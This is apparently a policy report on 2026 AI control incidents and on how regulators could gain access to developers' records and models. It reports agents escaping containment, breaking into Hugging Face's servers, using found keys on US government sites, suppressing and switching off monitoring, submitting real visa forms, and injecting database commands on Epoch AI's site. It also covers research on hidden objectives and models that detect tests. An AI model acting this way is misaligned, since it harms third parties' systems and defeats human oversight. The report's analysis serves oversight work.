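| Espionage campaign | Anthropic notices suspicious activity, mid-September 2025 | Public report, 13 November 2025 | About 2 months |
| Hugging Face breach | An OpenAI team sees the message board and forbidden internet access, late May 2026 | The alert that leads to the full investigation, 19 July | About 8 weeks |
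| Hugging Face breach | Alert after which staff let the test continue, 27 June | First break-in to Hugging Face's servers, 11 July | 14 days |
| Hugging Face breach | First break-in, 11 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face, 20 July | 9 days |
| Hugging Face breach | OpenAI makes the link, 20 July | Public disclosure by OpenAI, 21 July | 1 day |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | Model sends the tip | The tip comes to light | About 2 months |
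| UK institute's test | Test, July 2026 | The institute's report on its causes, October 2026 | About 3 months |
| OpenAI's September escape | An agent gets around network limits, 20 September | Automatic alert | 15 minutes |
| OpenAI's September escape | Escape, 20 September | Public disclosure, 25 September | 5 days |

In the Hugging Face case, most of the delay came before OpenAI understood what had happened, and it told others quickly after that. A law requiring a report within 72 hours or five days of discovery would have saved little time, because the reporting period would not have started until 20 July. Requiring OpenAI to monitor the test, or to treat the late May sighting as an incident in its own right, would have helped more.

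Monitoring let OpenAI detect the September incident without waiting for a victim to complain. An agent working on an information search got around the network restrictions of its training environment and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, 北京商报 reports. Comparing this delay with the one in July is not a fair measure of improvement, because the September incident was simpler and OpenAI was by then looking for this kind of behaviour.

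The table includes only incidents that someone eventually discovered, and more research into these cases could not remove that bias. If Anthropic hadn't searched its records, two companies might never have learned that a model had been in their systems, and there would have been no delay to report for either case.

### OpenAI's pauses and its halt system

OpenAI first responded to the breach by stopping the test and containing the research model. Staff began shutting down the test soon after the alert of 19 July. By 23 July they had reported that all work with that family of models had stopped, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model. On 29 July staff found another version from the same family still running and shut it down too, which shows that even a company that holds every copy of a model may not immediately know where they all are.

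On 18 August, OpenAI announced a wider slowdown, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It paused some reinforcement learning for models it intended to release. In this stage of training, models practise tasks and receive scores. Staff moved to security and safety work. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold when the company published its account of the breach on 26 August.

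OpenAI also changed its rules for responding to the most severe alerts. Staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, the people on call on Saturday 27 June would have needed a reason to let the test continue, rather than a reason to stop it. This is probably the most useful change OpenAI made, because it doesn't depend on anyone fully understanding a strange event.

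OpenAI announced a second pause in training on 25 September, and later gave its dates as 20 September to 1 October. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. ChatGPT and the services that OpenAI sells to other companies kept running during the pause.

On the same day, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes two of them. At the Department of Education, agents found access keys and used them to gather data that turned out to be public. Agents also took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere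 on the internet. OpenAI warned the agencies. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

No private information leaked in these events, so they look trivial if judged by harm. But, as with the invented freight agent at the port, an agent that uses any key it finds will eventually find one that gives access to private information.

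TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI's kill switch had failed in the September incident. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Training of OpenAI's most advanced models now runs without live internet access. Its strongest models continually look for ways out of the containment so that staff can close them.

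The 35 seconds start when someone gives the order to halt. In September, 18 minutes passed before a reviewer received the alert, and under the August rule the reviewer could then take up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If the same times applied today, the halt would take about one percent of the total time. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown automatically, which would remove most of the wait, but every severe false alarm would then cause an interruption.

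These pauses differ from the deployment corrections that developers had planned for in 2023. OpenAI paused training and internal tests, so customers lost nothing they already had, and the delays to research mostly affected OpenAI itself. That made the pauses easier to justify than withdrawing a popular product would have been. For the same reason, they offer little evidence of what OpenAI would do if a model with millions of users behaved in the same way.

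### California's subpoena and lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did not need SB 53 to investigate the Hugging Face incident. His office opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, at the end of the month, according to its announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* cites reports from about the same time of an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency.

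On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco under two much older parts of California law. One prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices, and the other lets the state act against a "public nuisance", meaning something that interferes with rights the whole community shares. The state argues that OpenAI assured the public it ran its tests under strict control, while it left out safeguards and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped.

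The state wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and to make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also asks for a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it is suing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two entities' penalties would total $400,000. Courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of customers a false statement reached, which could make the total far larger. The court-ordered changes are likely to matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

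OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, and promised to keep cooperating with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

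The reply is partly persuasive. Anthropic, Meta and a government institute all had tests that reached real systems within the same few months, and OpenAI has published more detail about its failure than most companies would. Suing the company that disclosed the most could lead others to disclose less, and the FAA chose to protect pilots' reports out of the same fear. But similar failures at other organisations do little to excuse OpenAI to the people whose servers were broken into, and the state's complaint is partly about what OpenAI did not disclose.

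During the investigation, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, but it had made only 27 of these incidents public, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint. The complaint accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and of answering subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. No court has ruled on these allegations.

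The complaint also relies on a disclosure from early October. According to Boone, OpenAI had discovered that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. Of the events made public in 2026, this one may come closest to falling under SB 53's rule on deception, because it involved a developer's own controls and apparently was not a test designed to provoke such conduct. Reports under the act are confidential, so it is unknown whether OpenAI filed one about this event.

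The incident counts from OpenAI and Anthropic do not show which company was more careless. OpenAI has admitted more than 80 incidents and Anthropic disclosed three from its review, but the two companies ran different tests, searched different records and may have defined incidents differently. "Lost control" could cover anything from the Hugging Face attack to an agent that opened a forbidden web page. Nobody can convert OpenAI's figure into a rate without the number of runs behind it.

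OpenAI's own count also grew as it searched more. On 28 July it wrote that it had found a small number of cases in which its models used other people's exposed credentials. By November the total for losses of control had passed 80. New incidents and a wider definition may explain some of the increase, but part of it probably comes from the additional searching. Companies that search less may therefore look safer, as with carmakers' crash data.

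For the same reason, these cases can show that such failures happen at several organisations, that victims may not notice them, and that a warning can get lost inside a developer, but not how common the failures are across the industry. The state would have to see OpenAI's records to find out whether the 50 or more incidents the company kept private were trivial or serious, and it was still fighting for those records when it filed the suit.

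## What regulators may see inside a developer, 2023 to 2026

Equal access would give a regulator a standing right to see whatever a developer's own safety staff can see, which goes further than a duty to report. A regulator with this right would not have to fight for incident records, whereas California was still fighting for them when it sued OpenAI.

Nuclear regulation in the United States already works this way. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule gives inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Some proposals for AI come close to this principle, though none seems to state it so plainly. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes licensing AI models much as the FAA certifies aircraft, with the regulator given full access to a model's internals so that it could repeat any experiment the developer can run. *Model access for third parties*,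 a post on an online forum, calls for "model access parity" between a developer's staff and outsiders such as safety researchers and auditors. Its author expects public models to lag three to six months behind the best internal ones.

Other proposals base the auditor's access on what someone outside the company would have. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) recommended giving auditors enough access to run wide-ranging tests from the position of a customer building on the model. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, suggested that auditors should have the access a thief would have after stealing the model. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, quotes this suggestion in *Facilitate appropriate access to AI systems for evaluation*.

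These comparisons lead to very different rights of access. A customer sees the product. A thief has the weights but no incident files, and cannot ask anyone why a test continued after an alert. Of the three, only an employee has the model and the records and can question colleagues.

In early July 2026, OpenAI's security responders did not know about the agents' message board. A regulator who saw only what that team saw would not have known about it either, so a useful right of access has to cover the whole company's records.

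### What each kind of access can answer

| Access to | Question a regulator could answer | Example from the Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Incident files and logs | What happened, and when did someone first notice? | The message board that a team saw in late May |
| Test results | What did the developer already know about the model? | Any earlier tests in which agents ignored their limits |
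| Staff, through interviews | Why did people decide as they did? | Why staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June |
| The model, through an interface | Does it do the same thing again, and under what conditions? | Whether ChatGPT's usual instructions prevent the behaviour |
| The model without its safeguards | What could it do if someone got past them? | How well the agents can hack |
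| Weights and internals | What produces the behaviour, and does it change when the model recognises a test? | Whether the agents treated the servers as real |

Regulators learn mainly about the company from files, test results and interviews, and about the model from the other kinds of access. Most research on access deals with the model because it was meant to improve testing before release, but after an incident the files and interviews with staff will often matter more.

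### Is it enough to test what a model outputs?

A tester with "black-box" access can only type inputs and read outputs, much like an ordinary user. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more access than this. A model accepts more possible inputs than anyone can try, so a tester who finds no failure cannot tell whether the model is safe or the search was poor.

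"White-box" access adds the weights and the calculations inside the model. A tester can use these to compute which changes to an input would push the model towards a harmful answer, instead of guessing. The tester can also train the model a little further to check whether a skill it seems to lack is absent or only suppressed. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, which includes training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

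*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) supports them with an experiment. The researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, which was to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers. Four teams who did not know the goal then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the goal, while the fourth, which could only use the model through an interface, did not. Four teams are a small sample, and the successful ones got much of their evidence from the training data, so the result supports giving outsiders access to training data at least as much as it supports giving them access to weights.

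White-box access can also help evaluators assess models that behave better when they recognise a test. When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers suppressed some of the internal signals associated with being tested, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some cases. This check cannot be done through prompts alone. Similar checks could help explain results like those of the UK AI Security Institute, whose replays could not fully separate the effects of better training from those of better test recognition.

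Some evidence weakens the case for giving regulators access to a model's weights. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) trained models to conceal a fact and compared ways of extracting it. In most of their settings, the best method was to write the first words of the model's answer and let it continue, which doesn't require the weights. Methods for reading a model's internals are also still immature, so a regulator might get full access and learn little from it.

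The access a regulator needs depends on what it is trying to find out. NTIA's *AI system access for researchers and other third parties* notes that inputs and outputs may be enough for a researcher checking whether a system discriminates unlawfully, but that assessing the harm from malicious use of an advanced model may require much more. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls the depth of access a central difficulty and finds little consensus on how outsiders should assess models or what should happen to the results. A regulator needs more access to rule out a dangerous skill than to confirm a particular failure, because a single clear example is enough to confirm a failure.

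### Deciding who may read what

Many objections to access concern who else might see the information. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed different disclosures for different readers. Only governments would receive details of how a developer trains its models, what training runs it plans and how customers use the models. Information about risks, safeguards and incidents, including near misses, would also go to other developers and independent experts.

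After the Hugging Face attack, for example, other developers could have learned that agents had built a message board and searched the internet for answers, without learning anything about how OpenAI trained its research model. Kolt and colleagues admit that the two categories overlap. A new way of making models follow instructions, for instance, is both a safeguard and a commercial advantage.

Under Kolt and colleagues' proposal, a developer would receive other companies' information only if it contributed its own. Each company could pay a deposit at the start, returned in instalments while it took part in good faith, to discourage it from dropping out. Some reports would hide developers' names from other developers, but not from any government body that could keep the information secure. Kolt and colleagues expect such a body to have technical competence, legal authority and independence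 as well, a combination they say governments will need to develop.

A regulator would learn far more from the scheme than from current incident reports, but the developer would still write the disclosures. Kolt and colleagues list misreporting, deliberate or not, among the obstacles, and suggest legal penalties and approved auditors to deter it. Both remedies work only if someone can compare the disclosures with the original records.

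### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission two main ways to look inside a developer. One is Article 91, which lets it demand the documents that the Act requires developers to keep, and any further information it needs to check whether they comply. This would normally include incident files and test results.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, but only in two situations. Either the documents were not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or the Office is investigating systemic risks, for example after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts and request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". (An API is an interface through which one program uses another.)

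The wording could cover a model's weights but doesn't mention them. It also doesn't specify whether the developer must supply a version without safeguards. Both points therefore depend largely on the implementing rules that Article 92 requires the Commission to adopt for these evaluations. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) recommends that evaluators get white-box access, versions without safeguards, related models, the separate components of the finished system, and the training data or descriptions of it.

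Neither article gives the Commission the power to interview staff or visit a developer's offices, though it can do both with the largest online platforms under another EU law, the Digital Services Act. The Commission can ask OpenAI in writing why a test continued after an alert, but the company's lawyers would probably draft the answer.

These powers give the Commission a less continuous view of a developer than equal access would. The Commission has to know what to ask for, and each request needs a legal basis and a purpose. Developers can also supply too little at first, as the AI Office thought OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. The Act's research exemption could exclude some unreleased models from these powers.

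### California's confidential summaries

California's SB 53 is unusual because it gives the state regular information about models that only a developer's staff can use. If a large developer assesses whether its internal use of a model could lead to a catastrophe, it must send a summary of the assessment to the Office of Emergency Services. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. They are exempt from the state's public records law.

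This is useful because it doesn't depend on an incident, but it gives the state far less access than the developer has. The state receives only the developer's summary of its own assessment, and SB 53 gives the office no general right to read the full assessment or test the model. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the law's approach as "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safety practices and public bodies check their claims. For internal use, the law so far relies much more on trust than on verification.

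*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) describes fuller reports that would cover misbehaviour by models separately from threats from the developer's own employees. The part on employees would go to the regulator as a confidential annex. If little had changed since the previous quarter, a developer could largely reaffirm its earlier safety argument and update figures such as the number of people with access and the number of security incidents. A sudden rise in one of these figures would give officials something specific to ask about.

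### Whistleblowers and the limits of their protection

If officials can't inspect a developer themselves, they depend partly on employees to tell them what a report left out. SB 53 protects some of these employees from retaliation when they warn the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it.

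The protection covers employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of OpenAI's safety staff would clearly qualify. A programmer who noticed the agents' message board might not, and a contractor at an outside testing company, like the one that tested Meta's model, probably would not. California's general whistleblower law protects a wider group of employees, but only when they report something they reasonably believe breaks the law. Since the Hugging Face attack apparently did not have to be reported under SB 53, an employee could easily have been unsure whether there was a breach to report.

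In November 2025 the EU's AI Office opened an encrypted channel for reporting breaches of the AI Act anonymously. The EU's legal protection against retaliation has applied to such reports since 2 August 2026. Like the channel, this protection concerns breaches of the law. Many of the people who know most about the leading models work in the United States.

Contracts can also discourage people from speaking out. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the condition and released former employees from it. Whistleblowers have still been important. A September 2026 letter to Senate leaders from civil society organisations, published by ARI (2026), cited several whistleblowers' accounts and the summer's incidents as reasons for binding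 federal rules. But a regulator can't rely on whistleblowers, because it can't know which failures nobody was willing to report.

### Agreements with the British and American institutes

Governments have obtained their deepest access to models by agreement. In 2023, several leading developers promised the British government "early or priority access" to models for safety research (quoted in Kolt and colleagues). Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute the same year.

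In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the companies had not yet let the institute test their models before release. Private testers also had trouble getting access. According to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a post from the blog AI Lab Watch, METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since.

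Access improved in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covering major new models before and after release. The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their public release.

The companies' accounts of this work, published in September 2025, are some of the best evidence that officials can help developers who give them deeper access. OpenAI gave the British institute unreleased versions of its safeguards, models trained to comply with harmful requests, and the chain of thought of its safety monitors. The institute sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. CAISI found that an attacker could take control of a user's session with OpenAI's agent, and OpenAI fixed the flaw within one business day.

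The agreements are weaker when a developer does not want help. A developer can limit access without refusing it by giving testers little time. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some testers had only days to examine OpenAI's latest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) reports that by September 2026 important developers had also committed to letting outside evaluators see their operations. The signatories of the letter ARI published welcomed such promises but pointed out that they "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

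### Inspectors at reactors and inside banks

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at American nuclear plants since the late 1970s, and usually has at least two at each site. The inspectors have an office at the plant, watch work in progress, read the operator's records and talk to staff. Plant employees are not allowed to warn each other that an inspector is coming. The NRC moves inspectors to another site after seven years at most, to keep them from growing too close to the company.

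Resident inspectors have missed serious damage. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The damage had developed over several years while resident inspectors were on site. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have noticed. Inspectors had seen some of the signs, such as rust clogging the plant's air filters, but had not understood what they meant. OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake with their agents' message board, and an on-site inspector might have made it too.

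American bank regulators also keep teams of examiners inside the largest banks. NTIA reports that the Alignment Research Center offered the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's teams as a model for AI. Banks are in some ways a closer comparison than reactors, because the examiners mostly need to see data, decisions and software.

The best evidence that examiners make a difference comes from 1983, when the regulator of savings banks moved a regional office from Little Rock to Dallas and most of the staff did not go with it. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, compared the savings banks in that region with similar ones elsewhere. Where supervision had lapsed, the banks took more risks, and their later failures were more costly. The study measures the effect of having examiners, not of stationing them on site, but it suggests that companies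 behave differently when they are supervised.

Even a large team of on-site examiners can miss a serious problem. In 2012 about 65 federal examiners were working permanently inside JPMorgan Chase when one of its offices lost more than $6 billion on a set of trades. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left the office's results out of some of its regular reports, and that the examiners had not followed up on the missing figures or on repeated breaches of risk limits. At Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, examiners did see problems. In its own review, the Federal Reserve counted 31 unresolved supervisory findings at the time of the collapse and blamed supervisors for not acting forcefully enough.

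Examiners can also start to see things as the bank does. After the financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor, to study its culture. His 2009 report described staff who deferred to the banks and avoided confrontation. One person told him they had seen the "capture" begin within three weeks of starting work. In 2012, the New York Fed fired Carmen Segarra, who examined Goldman Sachs for it. She later released secret recordings in which a superior pressed her to soften a finding about the bank. The New York Fed denied firing her over the finding, and a court threw out her lawsuit.

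The danger could be greater in AI, where a handful of developers pay several times a civil servant's salary. An examiner who might want a job at one of them has a reason to stay on good terms with these companies. Rotating examiners regularly and making them wait before joining a company they have examined would help, though both would make examiners harder to recruit.

### The SAFE AI Act's evaluators

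The draft SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined on 19 November 2026, would bring a similar arrangement to AI. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises safety frameworks, incident reports and "strong government oversight". It quotes Maloy, the only Republican of the three, on the need for "an outside set of eyes".

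*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before developers released them or used them internally. The models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Two competing bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent verification organisations. The White House is already moving towards independent verification. Its SI Force, a body concerned with "super intelligence", has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

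Covering internal use is important because several of the models in the 2026 incidents were not on sale or were running in a form that customers never see. But the evaluators' main task would be to test models. The Hugging Face attack began during a test, and whether the evaluators would have caught it depends on whether they could also read security alerts and question the people on call. Without access to the incident files, an evaluator working on site would be much less useful than a resident inspector at a nuclear reactor.

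Independent organisations could cost less than government evaluators and hire specialists more easily. But they have a reason to be lenient if developers choose and pay them. Government evaluators don't depend on developers for their income, though those who hope to work for one later may also have a reason to be lenient.

Hashim and colleagues think the draft's biggest problem is timing. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to take effect. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most of them would start in mid-2028. The sponsors are still asking for comments on the text.

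### Leaks, secrets, staff and blame

Security is the strongest objection to equal access. Every additional person or computer with access to a model's weights adds another way for the weights to leak. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) warns that such a leak can be irreversible, and that information about how a model was trained can by itself help someone build a similar one. A government office that held the weights of every leading model would also be a very attractive target for spies.

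The usual reply is that officials can examine a model without taking it away. Under "structured access", they work through a controlled interface on the developer's servers. This can allow some white-box methods, because the interface can return measurements from inside the model without revealing the weights. For the most sensitive material, cleared staff could work in a secure room at the developer's offices, on machines that record what they do. These precautions are a good answer for weights and source code, but they matter less for incident files, because leaking most of those would be embarrassing but not dangerous.

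Testing also carries risks. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. A regulator that receives models without safeguards therefore needs containment at least as good as a developer's, and it needs to be required to report its own incidents to someone outside the regulator.

Tiered access is the common answer to worries about trade secrets. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager recommend "minimally sufficient access", the least that a researcher needs for a particular task. That suits a university team with a defined question, but a regulator looking into an incident often doesn't know in advance what it needs. If OpenAI's incident files had been sorted by relevance in June 2026, the message board might well have been classed as irrelevant. Financial regulators have handled banks' secrets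 for decades, so a reasonable compromise is to let a few cleared officials see everything and to restrict what they may copy, take away or share with colleagues.

Too few people can do this work. Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to the private sector, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of OpenAI's plan for a federal framework, points out that the plan's main requirements rely on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. But there are only a few leading developers, and ten evaluators at each of six companies would be 60 people, which a national government could afford even at high salaries. Not all of them need to be machine-learning researchers. An experienced accident investigator could have asked why a test was still running after a security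 alert.

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) assume that regulators will know less than developers for some time, and treat this as a reason for close oversight. They think regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules in advance. If they are right, it would be a mistake to wait until regulators are experts before giving them access, because access is one of the main ways regulators could gain expertise.

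Shared blame is harder to deal with. A developer whose model causes harm could point out that government evaluators were present and raised no objection. Officials who foresee this may prefer not to look too closely, or may delay every approval to protect themselves. A law could state that an evaluator's presence or silence is not approval, which would leave the developer fully responsible for its own actions. That would work for officials who only observe, but it would be less convincing under the SAFE AI Act, in which the government would set the standards, run the tests and be able to block a model, and so would bear some responsibility for the models it allowed.

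## Proposals after the 2026 incidents: near misses, independent investigation and protection for candid reports

Officials who can read a developer's files still need to know which events to look for. The intruder in the Hugging Face attack was a company's own software acting without orders, and existing definitions did not fit that case well. On 16 October 2026, three federal agencies proposed a new definition.

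### What counts as a control incident

In 2026 NIST, CISA and the NSA, America's electronic intelligence agency, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. Its main term is "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the federal government's preferred name for advanced AI.

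A control incident is an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits their operator has set, explicitly or implicitly, to define the task or keep humans in charge. It can happen during development, testing or use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take it. If an agent obeys a malicious instruction hidden in an email, the agencies treat the action as instructed. The 2025 espionage campaign would not be a control incident, because people directed the agent.

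NIST's existing definition of a cybersecurity incident is an event that endangers information or a computer system, or breaks security rules. The computer system is the target in such an incident, whereas the AI system is the source of a control incident. The Hugging Face attack was both kinds of incident, but an agent that makes an unauthorised payment may cause only a control incident.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a real case involving Anthropic. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 applications, none of which the department processed. The model had left its practice environment and entered a live government process without any hacking.

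A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. This definition depends on how close the agent came to getting past its limits, while most others depend on how close the event came to causing harm. The invented freight agent's login to a port's scheduling system would probably count as a full control incident even though the agent changed nothing, whereas the OECD would call it a hazard.

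The definition also leaves out a lot. If a hospital's triage tool gives bad advice and a patient dies, the tool has done its job badly but has not broken any limit.

### Evidence, notice and the missing severity scale

Under the practices, developers should collect and keep evidence, tell affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Hoefer describes the evidence part as quite demanding. It includes reconstructing what the agents did, finding the root cause, writing an after-action report and keeping logs that are hard to tamper with. Such logs matter more now because OpenAI found in 2026 that agents inside the company could switch off monitoring.

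Developers should also give outsiders a way to report incidents to them. This would help a victim such as Hugging Face, which noticed the attack but did not know whose agents were responsible. In two of Anthropic's cases the victim never noticed the intrusion, so a reporting channel would not have helped.

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from a May workshop, distinguishes two kinds of disclosure. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a government body about an event that meets a threshold. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, meant to prevent incidents. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the leading developers' industry body, likewise calls for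 timely notice to "the right sets of actors". A developer can do one kind of disclosure and neglect the other. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, but that notice did not inform other developers, who learned about the attack from OpenAI's public posts.

The practices are voluntary, and they leave a common severity scale to future work. Under them, each organisation should set its own criteria and scores for now. One developer could therefore rate the visa applications as significant while another rated the same event as a glitch and told nobody. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists other unfinished work, including guidance on evidence and a clearer division of duties between developers, deployers and users.

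### The White House demands immediate disclosure

The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, had already gone further in early October, at least in its wording. Hoefer reports that it said AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair any harm. A few days later, at its first formal meeting, it put Emil Michael, a senior Department of War official, in charge of designing a process for this. The task force is interested in breaches, hacks and jailbreaks as well as control incidents, so its process could cover misuse that the federal practices leave out.

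A duty to disclose "immediately" is ambiguous unless it specifies when the time starts to run. The Philadelphia police complained of a delay of roughly two months over the false tip from Anthropic's model. But Anthropic noticed the tip only in late September and the police heard in early October, so a duty to disclose on discovery would have shortened the delay by a week or two at most.

The task force's demand seems to have had little effect so far. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta found that companies still decide how, when and what to report. Congress has not passed an AI incident law that would back the demand with penalties.

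### GovAI's seven recommendations

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argued in July that the Hugging Face attack showed a need for better rules on sharing information. In September, GovAI made seven recommendations for the EU and the American states. The recommendations differ widely in what they would have caught in 2026 and in what they would cost.

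One proposal is for developers to **report near misses** to regulators. Such a report would have been most useful in late May, when an OpenAI team saw agents using their message board and getting onto the internet. Regulators could have learned of this about six weeks before the first break-in at Hugging Face. They might not have prevented it, because they could have missed the warning just as OpenAI's staff did. But a follow-up question from a regulator would at least have made someone look again. The main burden is the time people spend writing and reading the reports.

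**Reporting duties could cover training, evaluation and internal use.** California, New York and Illinois already do this, so the change would matter most in the EU, where the research exemption leaves the question open. It would settle whether developers must report a test in which a model breaks into a real company's systems. Research agents often break small rules, and a duty to report every case could discourage the tests that reveal them. A sensible rule would require reports only when a model under test reaches a real outside system or defeats the developer's own monitoring.

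**Require independent investigations of serious events.** GovAI accepts that the voluntary investigations after the Hugging Face attack produced concrete lessons, but says that their limited scope left important questions open. An outside investigator with legal powers could have questioned the people who let the test continue on 27 June, and could have read the files on the more than 50 losses of control that OpenAI did not make public. This recommendation would probably take the most resources, because it needs specialists and secure access and takes up engineers' time while they are trying to fix the problem.

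**Agents' actions should be easier to attribute.** Hugging Face did not learn who was behind the intrusion until four days after announcing it. Reliable attribution would have shortened that delay and might have settled the dispute over what OpenAI's agents did at RubyGems. Agents could attach a signed identifier to their requests, but an agent that has escaped its limits might drop it, so developers would also need their own record of agents' outgoing traffic.

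**Rules should specify which data developers must keep.** Anthropic could find its three incidents only because it still had the records of more than 141,000 test runs. A developer that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had nothing to search, and would have looked safer. Storage is fairly cheap. Privacy is a bigger concern where the logs contain customers' conversations, which is a reason to set shorter retention periods for products than for tests.

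The most disputed of the seven proposals is to **try out safe harbours for candid, early reports**. Its effect depends on how much legal risk a report creates.

**One proposal is to require plans for fixing failures, checking the fixes and sharing the lessons.** A required check might have stopped OpenAI from restarting its tests in July with a repair that the agents got around within a day, though it would have caused some delay. Sharing lessons is less burdensome, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone applies them.

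An incident in October illustrates that last problem. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, an essay by a consultant (Neely, 2026), describes how the testing firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, where they tried to inject commands into the site's database and impersonated Epoch's staff. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they twice worked out that it was a copy and returned to the real one. By then OpenAI's account of agents searching for answers on other people's servers had been public for more than a month.

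### Who would investigate?

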